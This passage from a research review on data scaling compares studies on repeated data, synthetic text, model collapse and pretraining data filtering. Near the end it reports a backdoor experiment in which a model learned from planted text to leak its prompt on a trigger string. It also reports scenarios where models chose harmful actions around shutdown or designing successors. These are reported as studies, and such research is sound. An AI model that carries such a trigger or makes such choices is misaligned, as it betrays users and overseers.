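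Chai and Xiong reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on each of SlimPajama's seven sources, using 0.2 billion unique tokens and up to 16 epochs. For each source they calculated the unigram entropy, which measures how hard a token is to guess from token frequencies alone. After reaching its minimum, loss rose faster on sources with lower entropy (a correlation of −0.89). By 16 epochs, loss on GitHub code, the source with the lowest entropy, was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while loss on books hadn't risen.

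| | Li and colleagues | Chai and Xiong |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | One domain plus unrepeated web text | One source alone |
| Tokens per parameter | More than 100 | About 3 to 55 |
| Effect of an extra repeat on the run | Replaces web text | Makes training longer |
| Main measure | Repetition count with the lowest loss | Rise in loss after the lowest point |
| Better predictor of tolerance | Low loss | High unigram entropy |

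Li and colleagues and Chai and Xiong measured different things, which explains part of the conflict. Loss on a domain could reach its minimum late and then rise steeply, so the domain would be tolerant of repetition by Li and colleagues' measure and fragile by Chai and Xiong's. But this can't be the whole explanation, because code also reached its minimum earlier than web text in Chai and Xiong's experiment with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. After 12 epochs in that experiment, models trained on web pages were still better than after one epoch, while models trained on code were 0.16 to 0.25 bits per byte worse.

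### What could reconcile them

The difference is most likely due to the web text in Li and colleagues' runs. In their main experiment, repeating code four times also quadruples the amount of code in the mixture. The best number of repetitions can therefore be high because the domain benefits from a larger share, even if repeated tokens are much worse than new ones.

Li and colleagues ran a second experiment that separates these effects. They fixed the domain's share of training and compared a large amount of unique text with a smaller amount repeated up to four times. Repetition raised the loss only slightly for mathematics. The loss on Wikipedia rose a lot beyond two repeats, and the loss on code and medical text also rose more clearly than on mathematics. Code had seemed to tolerate repetition better than Wikipedia in the main experiment, but it behaved much like Wikipedia once its share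 was fixed, which brings the result for code closer to Chai and Xiong's.

Mixing in fresh text also seems to shrink the differences between domains in how much repetition hurts. In another of Chai and Xiong's experiments, models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, with half of the tokens from a subset repeated eight times and half new. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, the repetition raised loss by 0.027 bits per byte on code and 0.022 on web pages, a small gap compared with the one they found after repeating whole collections 12 times. However, the fresh half came from the same source as the repeated half, so the experiment doesn't show how adding fresh web text would affect training on repeated code.

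Two other studies confirm that mixing in other data can allow scarce text to be repeated many more times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* reports more than 2,000 runs, in which scarce text mixed with abundant general text was useful for 15 to 20 repeats. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, with only 4 million unique tokens from the target domain. Mathematics, code or instruction-following examples could be repeated about 32 times before loss on that domain rose. At 32 repeats, the target text made up only about 3% of training, whereas seven repeats made up between 17.5% and 70% in Li and colleagues' runs, which may be why their best repeat counts are so much lower.

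A higher ratio of tokens to parameters should also increase tolerance for repetition. Chai and Xiong's formula gives a critical count of about 8 at 100 tokens per parameter and 5.5 at 20. But this would change the ranking of domains only if some gained more than others. That is possible, since Luo and colleagues found that code needs more tokens per parameter than web text. Chai and Xiong varied the ratio and the repetition count together only on web pages, so their data can't show whether the gain differs by domain.

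Li and colleagues measured loss per token, while Chai and Xiong measured bits per byte. Within one domain and with one tokenizer, the two units differ only by a constant factor, so converting between them doesn't change the best repetition count or turn the flat curve for books into a rising one. Conversion could change which domain has the lowest loss, though, and so weaken or strengthen Li and colleagues' correlation.

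More seriously, that correlation rests on only four domains. The team plotted a point for every combination of domain, model size and amount of unique text, but points from the same domain aren't independent. If the best repetition counts had nothing to do with loss, four domains would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in 24. Chai and Xiong's correlation comes from seven sources, with one run for each combination of source and repetition count. They calculate that a relationship that strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

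There is also evidence that low loss does not itself make text more tolerant of repetition. When Li and colleagues increased the amount of unique text, loss on the domain fell, but the best repetition count hardly changed. Lovelace and colleagues repeated their whole study on FineWeb-Edu, where models reached lower loss than on FineWeb, but the overfitting constant P was only 5% smaller. Mathematics may tolerate repetition because of some other property that happens to accompany low loss in these domains.

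Loss and unigram entropy measure different things. A text can use a wide variety of tokens and still be easy to predict in context, for example if each step of a solution follows from the previous one. Under both rules, such a text would tolerate repetition well. The SlimPajama sources don't include a collection like Li and colleagues' mathematical problems and worked solutions, so only the results on code and Wikipedia can be compared directly between the two studies.

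The training recipes also differed. Li and colleagues used dropout, which randomly disables parts of the model during training, and kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. Chai and Xiong used no dropout or weight decay and lowered the learning rate toward the end. Li and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate earlier made overfitting start after fewer repeats. This could explain why Chai and Xiong's models generally tolerated fewer repeats, but not why code did so much worse than books.

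The evidence for heavier repetition is strongest for mathematics, which held up in both of Li and colleagues' experiments. The evidence for code is weaker, and its low loss is a poor reason to repeat it more than other text. Training on Li and colleagues' four domains without web text, and on Chai and Xiong's seven sources with it, would show whether mixing changes how the domains rank. Until someone does this, a developer can get a more reliable repetition count by testing each scarce domain in the mixture that the large model will use, with the same number of tokens per parameter and the same share of unique text.

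## Whether synthetic text scales like human text

When text is scarce, a developer can have a language model write more instead of repeating what exists. How well this synthetic text lowers loss depends on how the model produced it. Some developers have a model rephrase existing web pages, for example as encyclopedia articles or as questions and answers. Others have it write new textbook-style chapters from an outline. In a third case, each generation of models learns from text that the previous generation wrote, either by design or because generated pages have spread across the web. Training on artificial sequences before ordinary text is a separate technique. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found that it never beat training on ordinary text with the same compute.

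### How generated text loses rare patterns

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) make the pessimistic case in *A Tale of Tails*. They treat language as a list of patterns ranked from most to least common, where the pattern at rank i has frequency proportional to i^(−β). In their simplest model, a learner gets a pattern right if it appeared at least once in the training data.

If β is 1.5, the most common pattern makes up 38% of the text, the 100th makes up 0.04%, and the 10,000th makes up 0.00004%. A model trained on 100,000 examples has seen the 100th pattern about 38 times, but there is only a 4% chance that it has seen the 10,000th. It can't write a pattern it has never seen, so the text it generates contains few patterns rarer than about the 1,000th. Developers often block unlikely tokens to keep the output coherent, which makes this cutoff sharper.

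The patterns beyond the cut make up 2.4% of human text, and a second model trained only on the generated text can't learn them. The table shows the second model's error rate on human text in this example.

| Training examples | Errors after training on human text | Errors after training on text cut at the 1,000th pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| 10,000 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 100,000 | 2.0% | 2.6% |
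| 1 million | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 10 million | 0.4% | 2.4% |

A developer who compared the two kinds of text on up to 10,000 examples would see no difference. In general, the error for T examples and a cut at rank k is roughly proportional to

T^(−(1−1/β)) + k^(−(β−1))

The first term keeps falling with more data, while the second stays constant and acts like a higher irreducible loss. Each further generation adds another constant of about the same size, so the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. This gradual worsening is called model collapse.

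Generation can also make rare patterns rarer without removing them. The error then keeps falling, but as T^(−(β−1)/β′), where β′ is the steeper exponent of the generated text. If β is 1.5 and β′ is 2, the data exponent drops from 0.33 to 0.25. (The paper states that β′ is smaller than β, which would make learning faster, so this is probably a slip.)

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They had it complete passages from Wikipedia, fine-tuned on the completions, and repeated the process. The first generation's text was somewhat useful, but the second's was much less so. They also trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. With correct examples, it learned new divisors in bursts. When it trained only on another model's answers, some of these abilities never appeared.

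### Adding to human text instead of replacing it

A little human text can prevent much of this damage. In the simple model, if a share π of the examples is human text, the plateau ends after roughly k^β/π examples. With a cut at the 1,000th pattern and 2% human text, that is about 1.6 million examples. The error then falls at the original rate, but reaching a given error takes 50 times as much data as with human text alone. This full recovery applies to tasks with one right answer, such as arithmetic. For ordinary text, where several continuations are possible, training on distorted probabilities leaves an error that more data can't remove. Even so, mixing in 2% of the original text greatly reduced the harm in the Llama 2 experiment.

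Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that most studies of collapse discard the old data at each generation, whereas real training sets tend to accumulate. In their mathematical analysis of linear regression, replacing the data adds the same error at every generation, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, the error added by generation i shrinks as 1/i². Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, the total error stays below 1.65 times its starting value.

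They also trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories. Each generation of models wrote a dataset as large as the original to train the next. Loss rose when the new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when they kept the original data and added each synthetic dataset to it. Larger training sets don't fully explain the difference, because loss still rose, though more slowly, when they trained on purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate.

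This is good evidence that collapse depends on discarding the original text. It is weaker evidence about the loss of rare patterns, because TinyStories was written by GPT models and has few rare patterns to lose. A limit on the error also doesn't mean that synthetic text is as useful as the same amount of human text.

### Rephrased pages and textbooks

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared rephrased and textbook-style text directly. They trained more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They generated most of the synthetic text with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and measured loss on English text from 15 sources, excluding code and mathematics collections.

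| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web | Reaches the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with larger data budgets |
| Textbook-style text only | Notably higher loss |
| One-third textbook-style, two-thirds web | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbook-style, one-third web | Higher loss |

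The best share of rephrased text in the training data was about 30% in most settings. The best share of textbook-style text was often below 5% for small models and data budgets but rose with scale.

Kang and colleagues fitted a separate scaling law to each mixture but compared the mixtures by irreducible loss rather than exponent. Their curves still show that the mixtures differ in more than the coefficient, because the speed-up is largest at larger data budgets and the curve for one-third textbook-style text crosses the curve for web text.

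Their estimates of irreducible loss are lowest when one-third of the training data is Wikipedia-style rephrasing. But the estimates are also lower for pure textbook-style text than for web text, even though the textbook-style text did worse in the experiments, so they are a poor guide to results at very large scale.

The web text in this comparison was unfiltered, so part of the speed-up may come from cleaning up bad pages, which a good filter could also do. Synthetic text written by a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was better than text written by one with 3 billion, but using one with 70 billion brought no further improvement.

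### What rephrasing changes in the law

*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly which part of the law changes. Roberts and colleagues mixed FineWeb-Edu with rewritten versions of its pages in eleven proportions, from 0 to 100% rewrites. The rewrites came from the dataset in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), which found that turning pages into tables, mathematics problems, tutorials and lists of questions works better than earlier methods. Roberts and colleagues measured average loss on Paloma, a set of 16 text sources.

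Their law assumes that rewrites change only the irreducible loss. To check this, they measured how much each share of rewrites changed the loss compared with using none, at compute budgets spanning a factor of more than 3,000. The change for each share was nearly the same at every budget, so the results fell close to a single curve. The typical error was 0.004 bits per byte, and the largest gain from rewrites was about 0.08. This is the best evidence so far that rephrased text leaves the exponents roughly unchanged, although it comes mainly from one web collection and one rewriting model.

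A fixed gain in loss can also make a speed-up grow with scale, because closing the same gap takes more and more human text as reducible loss shrinks. Roberts and colleagues estimate that at 10^22 operations, a model trained without rewrites needs 5 times as many tokens to match the best mixture. Another fit that included more of their runs gives an estimate of 12 times as many, with a range of 6 to 45.

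For a share R of rewrites, they write the irreducible loss as

E(R) = E₀ − u · ln(1 − (1 − p)R) − v · ln(q + (1 − q)R)

The constants u and v describe how much of the test text is closer to human pages and how much is closer to the rewrites. The constants p and q describe how well the rewrites cover the first part and how well human pages cover the second. The first logarithm measures how much removing human text hurts, and the second measures how much adding rewrites helps. The table uses the fitted values of these constants.

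| Share of rewrites | Change in irreducible loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.076 |
| 33% | −0.083 |
| 100% | −0.015 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 10%, because a small amount of text of a kind the training data lacks helps a lot. Training only on rewrites loses most of the gain, as one would expect if rewriting drops some patterns from the original pages.

The best share also depends on how much compute rewriting takes. A model with M parameters uses about 2M operations to read each token and another 2M to write one, while training a model with N parameters takes 6N operations per token. The rewriting model had 1.7 billion parameters, so rewriting a token takes twice as much compute as training a 0.55-billion-parameter model on it, but only 5% as much as training a 22-billion-parameter model on it. Under the fitted law, the best share rises from less than 10% at 3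 × 10^18 operations to 32% at 10^22. Of the four shares tested at 10^22 operations, 32% gave the lowest loss, which was within 1.1% of the prediction.

### The value of a rephrased token

When human text is scarce, it can be rephrased or repeated exactly, but Chai and Xiong found that exact repeats become less valuable as the number of epochs rises. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained models with 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text. Repeating this text as many times as was useful gave a loss of 3.55. Adding 32 rephrased versions of each page lowered the loss to 3.41, where it seemed to level off.

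By their estimate, the improvement was equivalent to having 1.48 times as much human text, or 96 million extra tokens. The rephrased pages contained about 3.7 billion tokens, so each rephrased token was worth only about a fortieth of a new human one. Splitting each page into parts and inserting generated explanations between them raised the multiplier from 1.48 to 1.80, so the arrangement of synthetic text matters as well as the amount.

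*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports a higher value. Starting with 0.8 billion human-written tokens and a model with 400 million parameters, it found that generated text was worth 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repetition. The figure was 3.7 for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 3.4 for one with 2 billion. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Kim and colleagues, who compare loss with a carefully tuned baseline, whereas this paper uses repetition as the baseline and also reports test results.

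Researchers disagree about whether paraphrasing training text still helps as models grow. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) projects that it stops helping beyond 7 billion parameters. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study of rephrasing with up to trillions of tokens, also reports that gains are harder to achieve with larger models. However, Roberts and colleagues' 22-billion-parameter model had a lower loss with 32% rewrites (0.983) than without them (1.061). A third of that improvement came from just one of the 16 sources, a collection of code, and the gains on ordinary web pages were small. Paraphrasing could therefore stop helping large models on web text but still help them on other sources.

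Rewriting can help without relying on a stronger model's knowledge. Roberts and colleagues also trained rewriting models on the same 5 billion tokens as the target models, plus a few million tokens of examples from a stronger model. Target models with up to 3 billion parameters still did better with the rewrites than with only repeating the original text.

### Synthetic mathematics problems

Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, studied synthetic text aimed at one skill. They had large models write mathematics questions and answers based on 520,000 web documents, then fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on up to 7.4 million examples, or 4.5 billion tokens. They measured the error rate on the MATH competition problems and fitted

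error = E + B/(D₀ + D^b)

D₀ stands for what the model had learned about mathematics before fine-tuning. The exponent b was 0.34 for the smallest model and had the same, higher value for the other two. Curves fitted to smaller amounts of data closely predicted the accuracy of the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models when fine-tuned on all the examples (60.0% and 71.3%).

The paper also reports that progress slows beyond about 300 billion tokens, but that is more than 60 times as much data as the team used. The same curves predict that the 3-billion-parameter model will overtake the larger one, reaching 84.4% against 83.2% at 4 trillion tokens. This is implausible and suggests that the estimated limits are wrong. The study had no matching series of human-written problems, so we can't tell from its exponents whether synthetic mathematics scales faster or slower than human mathematics.

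With only 2,000 source documents, rephrasing existing questions soon stopped improving scores, but combining concepts from the documents into new questions kept improving them up to 300,000 questions.

### Forecasts when synthetic text targets a skill

Developers often use synthetic text to strengthen particular skills, which can make loss on web text misleading. Roberts and colleagues measured an example of this in runs at 10^22 operations. The two models in the table had the same size and number of training tokens and differed only in the share of rewrites in their training data.

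| Test text | Loss without rewrites (bits per byte) | Loss with 32% rewrites | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 web pages | 0.827 | 0.828 | +0.1% |
| WikiText | 0.682 | 0.673 | −1% |
| RedPajama | 0.946 | 0.775 | −18% |
| 100 programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | −37% |

A forecaster who measured loss only on C4 would see no progress while loss on code fell by more than a third. FineWeb-Edu has very little code, but the rewriting model was trained on a lot of it. Less than 1% of the lines in the rewrites were code, but the rewrites had more lists, tables and headings than the original pages.

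Test scores can differ from loss on human text in the same way. *It's All Training* (2026) trained a model with 600 million parameters entirely on synthetic text that included instructions and answer formats. The model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than matching models trained on Wikipedia or educational documents, even after those models were further trained to follow instructions. Purely synthetic training would look like a poor choice if judged by loss on human text, the measure used in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

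In one experiment from *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), loss on two collections of human text kept falling as the amount of synthetic text grew, but most question-answering scores peaked at around 75 billion synthetic tokens and then dropped.

Measuring loss on the targeted skill avoids the first problem, but the forecast can still fail. Roberts and colleagues fitted separate laws for question answering, mathematics and code, then used the best settings under each law to train a model at 10^22 operations. Measured loss exceeded the prediction by 4% for question answering, 14% for mathematics and 32% for code, while the error for average loss on Paloma was about 1%. They suggest that their training recipe, tuned on Paloma, suited code less well, and that the training data contained too little code for a reliable fit. An accurate forecast of average loss is therefore weak evidence that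 a forecast for code will be accurate, even when both come from the same set of models.

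## Whether models with equal loss have equal abilities

Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss had about equal test scores, but they trained all their models on one data mixture. A harder test is to compare the abilities of models that were trained on different data but have the same general loss. No experiment does this perfectly. The study that matched models most closely on loss measured abilities only through another loss, and most studies of dangerous knowledge or misbehavior matched models on general test scores instead of loss. Even so, these studies give good evidence that two models can look the same on general measures and differ a lot in particular abilities.

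### The same average loss with different training data

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested more than 6,000 saved models and found that changing the training data moved models onto a different loss-to-loss curve. When they changed other parts of the training one at a time, a new tokenizer or architecture usually had a small effect, and model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost none. Data is the main factor but may not be the only one. One group of public models deviated from the curve without a change of data, perhaps because they used the same parameters for their first and last layers.

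The table compares two of their Llama models, each with 417 million parameters and about 8 billion training tokens.

| Loss on | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Trained on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five text collections, average | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Correct answers on five tests, average | 4.04 | 4.78 |
| MMLU | 2.24 | 5.33 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.73 | 6.25 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.26 | 5.63 |
| HellaSwag | 3.02 | 2.95 |
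| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 3.96 | 3.76 |

The two models have the same average loss on text, but their average test losses differ by 0.74. Replacing Llama with Mamba changed the average test loss by only 0.16 with FineWeb-Edu and 0.03 with C4.

The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, did better on exam and science questions, while the one trained on C4 did slightly better on questions about everyday situations. Without MMLU, the overall gap between them shrinks to about a fifth of its size. The difference on MMLU could come mostly from familiarity with the format of exams rather than from knowledge. The answer in the usual version of MMLU is one of four letters, so a model that gives each letter a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Both models had higher losses than that.

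### Predicting which data is better

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, compared models by accuracy instead. They prepared 25 versions of training data, including web collections with different filters and a mixture with its code or mathematics removed. On each version, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter and three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models.

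Predictions based on models with 150 million parameters correctly picked which of two versions of the training data would produce the better billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The better model was the one with the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests. The effects of data on ability are therefore fairly stable over this range, and a developer can detect many of them by testing small models.

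The 25 versions form 300 pairs, so an accuracy of 80% means about 60 wrong choices. Some of these are probably due to chance, because the standard deviation of scores between seeds on the same data could reach 2 percentage points. In other cases, one version overtook another as the models grew. A scaling law can in principle predict such a crossing, but none of the eight methods that Magnusson and colleagues tried chose better than ranking the versions at a single small size with the same compute.

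Accuracy also depended heavily on the test:

- On ARC-Easy, even very small models usually picked the better data.
- HellaSwag needed far more compute.
- SocialIQA, a test about social situations, was hard to predict at every size.
- On BoolQ, predictions beat guessing only when they came from partly trained copies of the billion-parameter models themselves.

Small models solved almost none of the HumanEval and MBPP programming problems, so their success rates were useless for choosing training data. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability that the small models gave to correct solutions, they picked the better data about 80% of the time. On two sets of mathematics problems, small models could predict which data would raise the probability that the larger model gave to correct solutions, but not which data would make it solve more problems.

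### A minimum share of the mixture

Small models can also be misleading because they learn nothing from a domain that larger models learn well. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with models trained on a mix of web pages and biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the team tested whether models could complete these facts exactly.

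A model with 70 million parameters, trained on text that included 320,000 biographies, memorized almost none of them when they made up 25% or less of the text. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when their share exceeded 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, had near-zero accuracy at a share of 30% and 80% accuracy at a share of 40%. Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, the smaller model memorized almost none of the biographies even after training on each one about 3,000 times.

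Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing a model to someone packing a knapsack. The model can store only a limited amount of information, M, and training minimizes

r · (loss on biographies) + (1 − r) · (loss on web pages)

where r is the share of biographies. If each fact comes up with frequency p within the biographies, using one more unit of capacity on them lowers the total by r·p. Suppose loss on web pages is C + A/M^a, where C, A and a are constants. One more unit used on web pages then lowers the total by about (1 − r)·a·A/M^(a+1).

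In a small model, the second gain is larger, so the best use of all its capacity is to learn web pages. This gain shrinks as the model grows, and the two gains become equal when

M^(a+1) = (1 − r) · a · A/(r · p)

Above this size, the model uses extra capacity to learn the biographies until it has learned them all. The minimum share needed is therefore roughly proportional to 1/(p·M^(a+1)) when the share is small.

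The same argument explains why the jump is hard to see in general loss. At the threshold, an extra unit of capacity lowers the total loss by the same amount whether the model uses it for web pages or biographies, so the total loss keeps falling smoothly when the model starts to learn the biographies. Loss on web pages stops improving for a while, but this pause is short if the biographies contain little information.

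The change is even harder to see when it affects only a small share of the text. If a set of facts makes up 0.1% of the text and learning them lowers the loss on that portion by 2 nats, the average loss falls by only 0.002 nats, well within the noise of most scaling experiments.

Gu and colleagues tested the formula by making some biographies appear more often than others. From the loss curve for web pages, they predicted that the lowest frequency a model of size M could learn would fall as M^(−1.28), and they measured M^(−1.15). At the measured rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that appear about a fourteenth as often. They found a similar pattern in Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training data. The jump also occurred for a simple skill, calculating the slope between two points, when they mixed worked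 examples into mathematical web pages.

How often each fact appears matters, as well as the domain's share of the training data. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues discarded almost half the biographies and repeated the rest more often, and accuracy rose from near zero to 40%. When they kept slightly more of the biographies, accuracy was again near zero.

This matters for forecasting because the share of high-quality domains tends to fall as training budgets grow, as Li and colleagues note in their work on repeated data. Suppose a developer makes both the model and its training data ten times as large but can't find more text from a scarce domain. The domain's share falls to a tenth of what it was, but the minimum share needed to learn it falls to about a fourteenth, so the larger model may still learn it. If the developer instead trains a model of the same size on ten times as much web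 text, the domain's share falls but the minimum doesn't. The new model could then have a lower general loss but know less about the scarce domain.

Real domains are unlikely to show such a sharp jump. Wikipedia, for example, mixes common facts with rare ones and simple facts with difficult ideas, and each could have its own threshold. The domain's average score would then rise gradually, even if the model learned individual facts suddenly.

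### Small changes that general measures miss

A model can learn simple or repetitive material from a tiny share of its training data. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens, altering 1.8% of them to run ten experiments at once. They then compared the result with the original model.

Replacing 0.09% of the training text with synthetic mathematics problems clearly improved the model's results on such problems, including some that needed more steps than any in training. Another 0.01% of the text described invented people and things, and after training the model could answer a quarter of the questions about them. In a third experiment, the model learned from its training text to leak its prompt whenever a particular string of characters appeared.

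The model's overall performance hardly changed. Bordt and Pawelczyk mainly wanted to show that researchers can combine experiments to save compute, but their results are also evidence that measures of overall performance can miss new abilities and planted behaviors.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on biological threats. Their strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,200, such as the names of viruses and laboratory methods. They replaced the removed documents, 8% to 9% of the total, with other text so that every model had the same amount of training.

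They measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that cover topics related to biological weapons but are not dangerous in themselves. The questions are easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, so they left out those that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the options.

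| Test | No filter | Strictest filter | Strict filter, loosened late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related questions, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Threat-related questions, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Four general tests, average | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing gives about 25% on the threat-related questions. The strictest filter therefore removed about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing on the first version and all of it on the second. The average general score fell by half a point with one filter and rose by about two points with the other.

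The filtered models also remained resistant to learning the removed material when O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific papers on those topics. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. One failed quickly even when the extra training used ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not change the filtered models' knowledge of threats. This is strong evidence that the filtered models had never learned the material, whereas models with added safeguards still had knowledge that training could recover.

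The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a search tool could make up for much of the knowledge they lacked. The questions test factual knowledge, so the results can't establish whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

O'Brien and colleagues compared general test scores, not loss. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic came closer to holding loss constant in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models with and without the filter. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, which cut the margin over guessing by a third. Perplexity on prose and code, which rises and falls with loss, didn't change significantly, and neither did scores on MMLU.

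The 2.9-point drop is larger than the margins of error, but the unfiltered model scored only 9 points above guessing, so it is uncertain how much the same filter would lower the score of a much more knowledgeable model. Results also depended on the filter. When Chen and colleagues had a stronger model check the documents the classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly raised the score on weapons questions.

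Developers already filter some of their training data. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model describes removing harmful text from the pretraining data, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. If two developers filtered their data differently, they could publish the same log-perplexity on a sample of code while their models differed in how well they answered questions about biological weapons.

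### What a model can do and what it tends to do

These experiments all measure capability, which is what a model can do. Safety also depends on propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, a model could be capable of deceiving its users but rarely do it, or it could attempt to deceive them often but do it badly.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied how training text about AI affects the way models tend to behave. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One used ordinary data, and another used data without most discussion of AI. The other two used ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

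The team then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, such as designing a successor or facing shutdown, and asked them to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to about two-thirds of these scenarios, and the team held out the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

| Training data | Questions covered by the documents | Held-out questions |
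|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% on the held-out questions is good evidence that examples of good behavior changed the model's choices beyond the situations in the documents. The evidence that bad examples cause harm is weaker, because they made no difference on the held-out questions, and 45% and 51% are both close to the 50% expected from choosing at random. The model trained on ordinary data may have had no strong tendency either way.

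Much of the difference remained after the team trained all four models to act as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. The model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary model, though the team had expected it to do worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away later.

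The models aren't perfectly matched in general ability. Adding the good examples lowered the average score on seven general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Removing discussion of AI lowered it by only about one point, so comparing the model without it to the original is a cleaner test. The team also trained only one model on each kind of data. The questions measure which of two actions a model picks, which may differ from what it would do on a long task with real tools.

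Capability and propensity seem to respond differently to the same change in data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge because such knowledge comes from few documents. A tendency such as using toxic language needs no precise facts, and earlier studies found that removing toxic text could make models easier to provoke after safety training. This fits with Tice and colleagues' results, in which adding good examples did much more than removing text about AI. Later training can also change both capability and propensity, and a base model's loss can't reflect those changes.

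### Measuring loss on the right text

One objection is that these experiments only show that general loss is the wrong loss to measure. A developer worried about biological weapons could instead measure loss on text about biological weapons. Gu and colleagues' experiments are good evidence for this objection, because the sudden jump in memorized biographies also appeared in the loss on biographies.

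Rathi and Radford (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages after filtering out medical content, their harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. One filter removed whole documents, and another hid individual medical words and phrases. They measured loss separately on medical papers, biology papers and papers from other fields.

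With the word-level filter, the largest model had the same loss on medical papers as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 7,000 times less compute. With the document filter, the difference was about 30 times. The 7,000 figure is uncertain because it is larger than the range of compute in the experiments and so relies on extrapolation. But the gap grew steadily with scale, which means that the filter lowered the scaling exponent for medical text.

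Consistent with their loss, the largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable decline in other subjects. These tests were necessary because the filter directly stops the model from learning to predict medical words, so the high loss on those words is partly a direct result of the filtering method. Anthropic lists a similar limitation for GRAM, an experimental method for controlling access to dual-use abilities, because its evaluations used next-token prediction instead of real tasks.

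So the objection is largely right about knowledge, as long as the developer knows which knowledge to look for and has suitable text. Rathi and Radford tried to remove all of medicine, which is a large field, but a dangerous ability may depend on much less text. If the relevant passages make up 1% of a sample of biology papers, lowering the loss on them by a full nat lowers the sample's average by only 0.01 nats, so the developer would have to measure the loss on those passages separately.

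Some abilities may not be learned from any distinct set of texts. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities could be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. General loss might predict these abilities better than it predicts knowledge of isolated facts, because a model couldn't improve in general without also gaining them.

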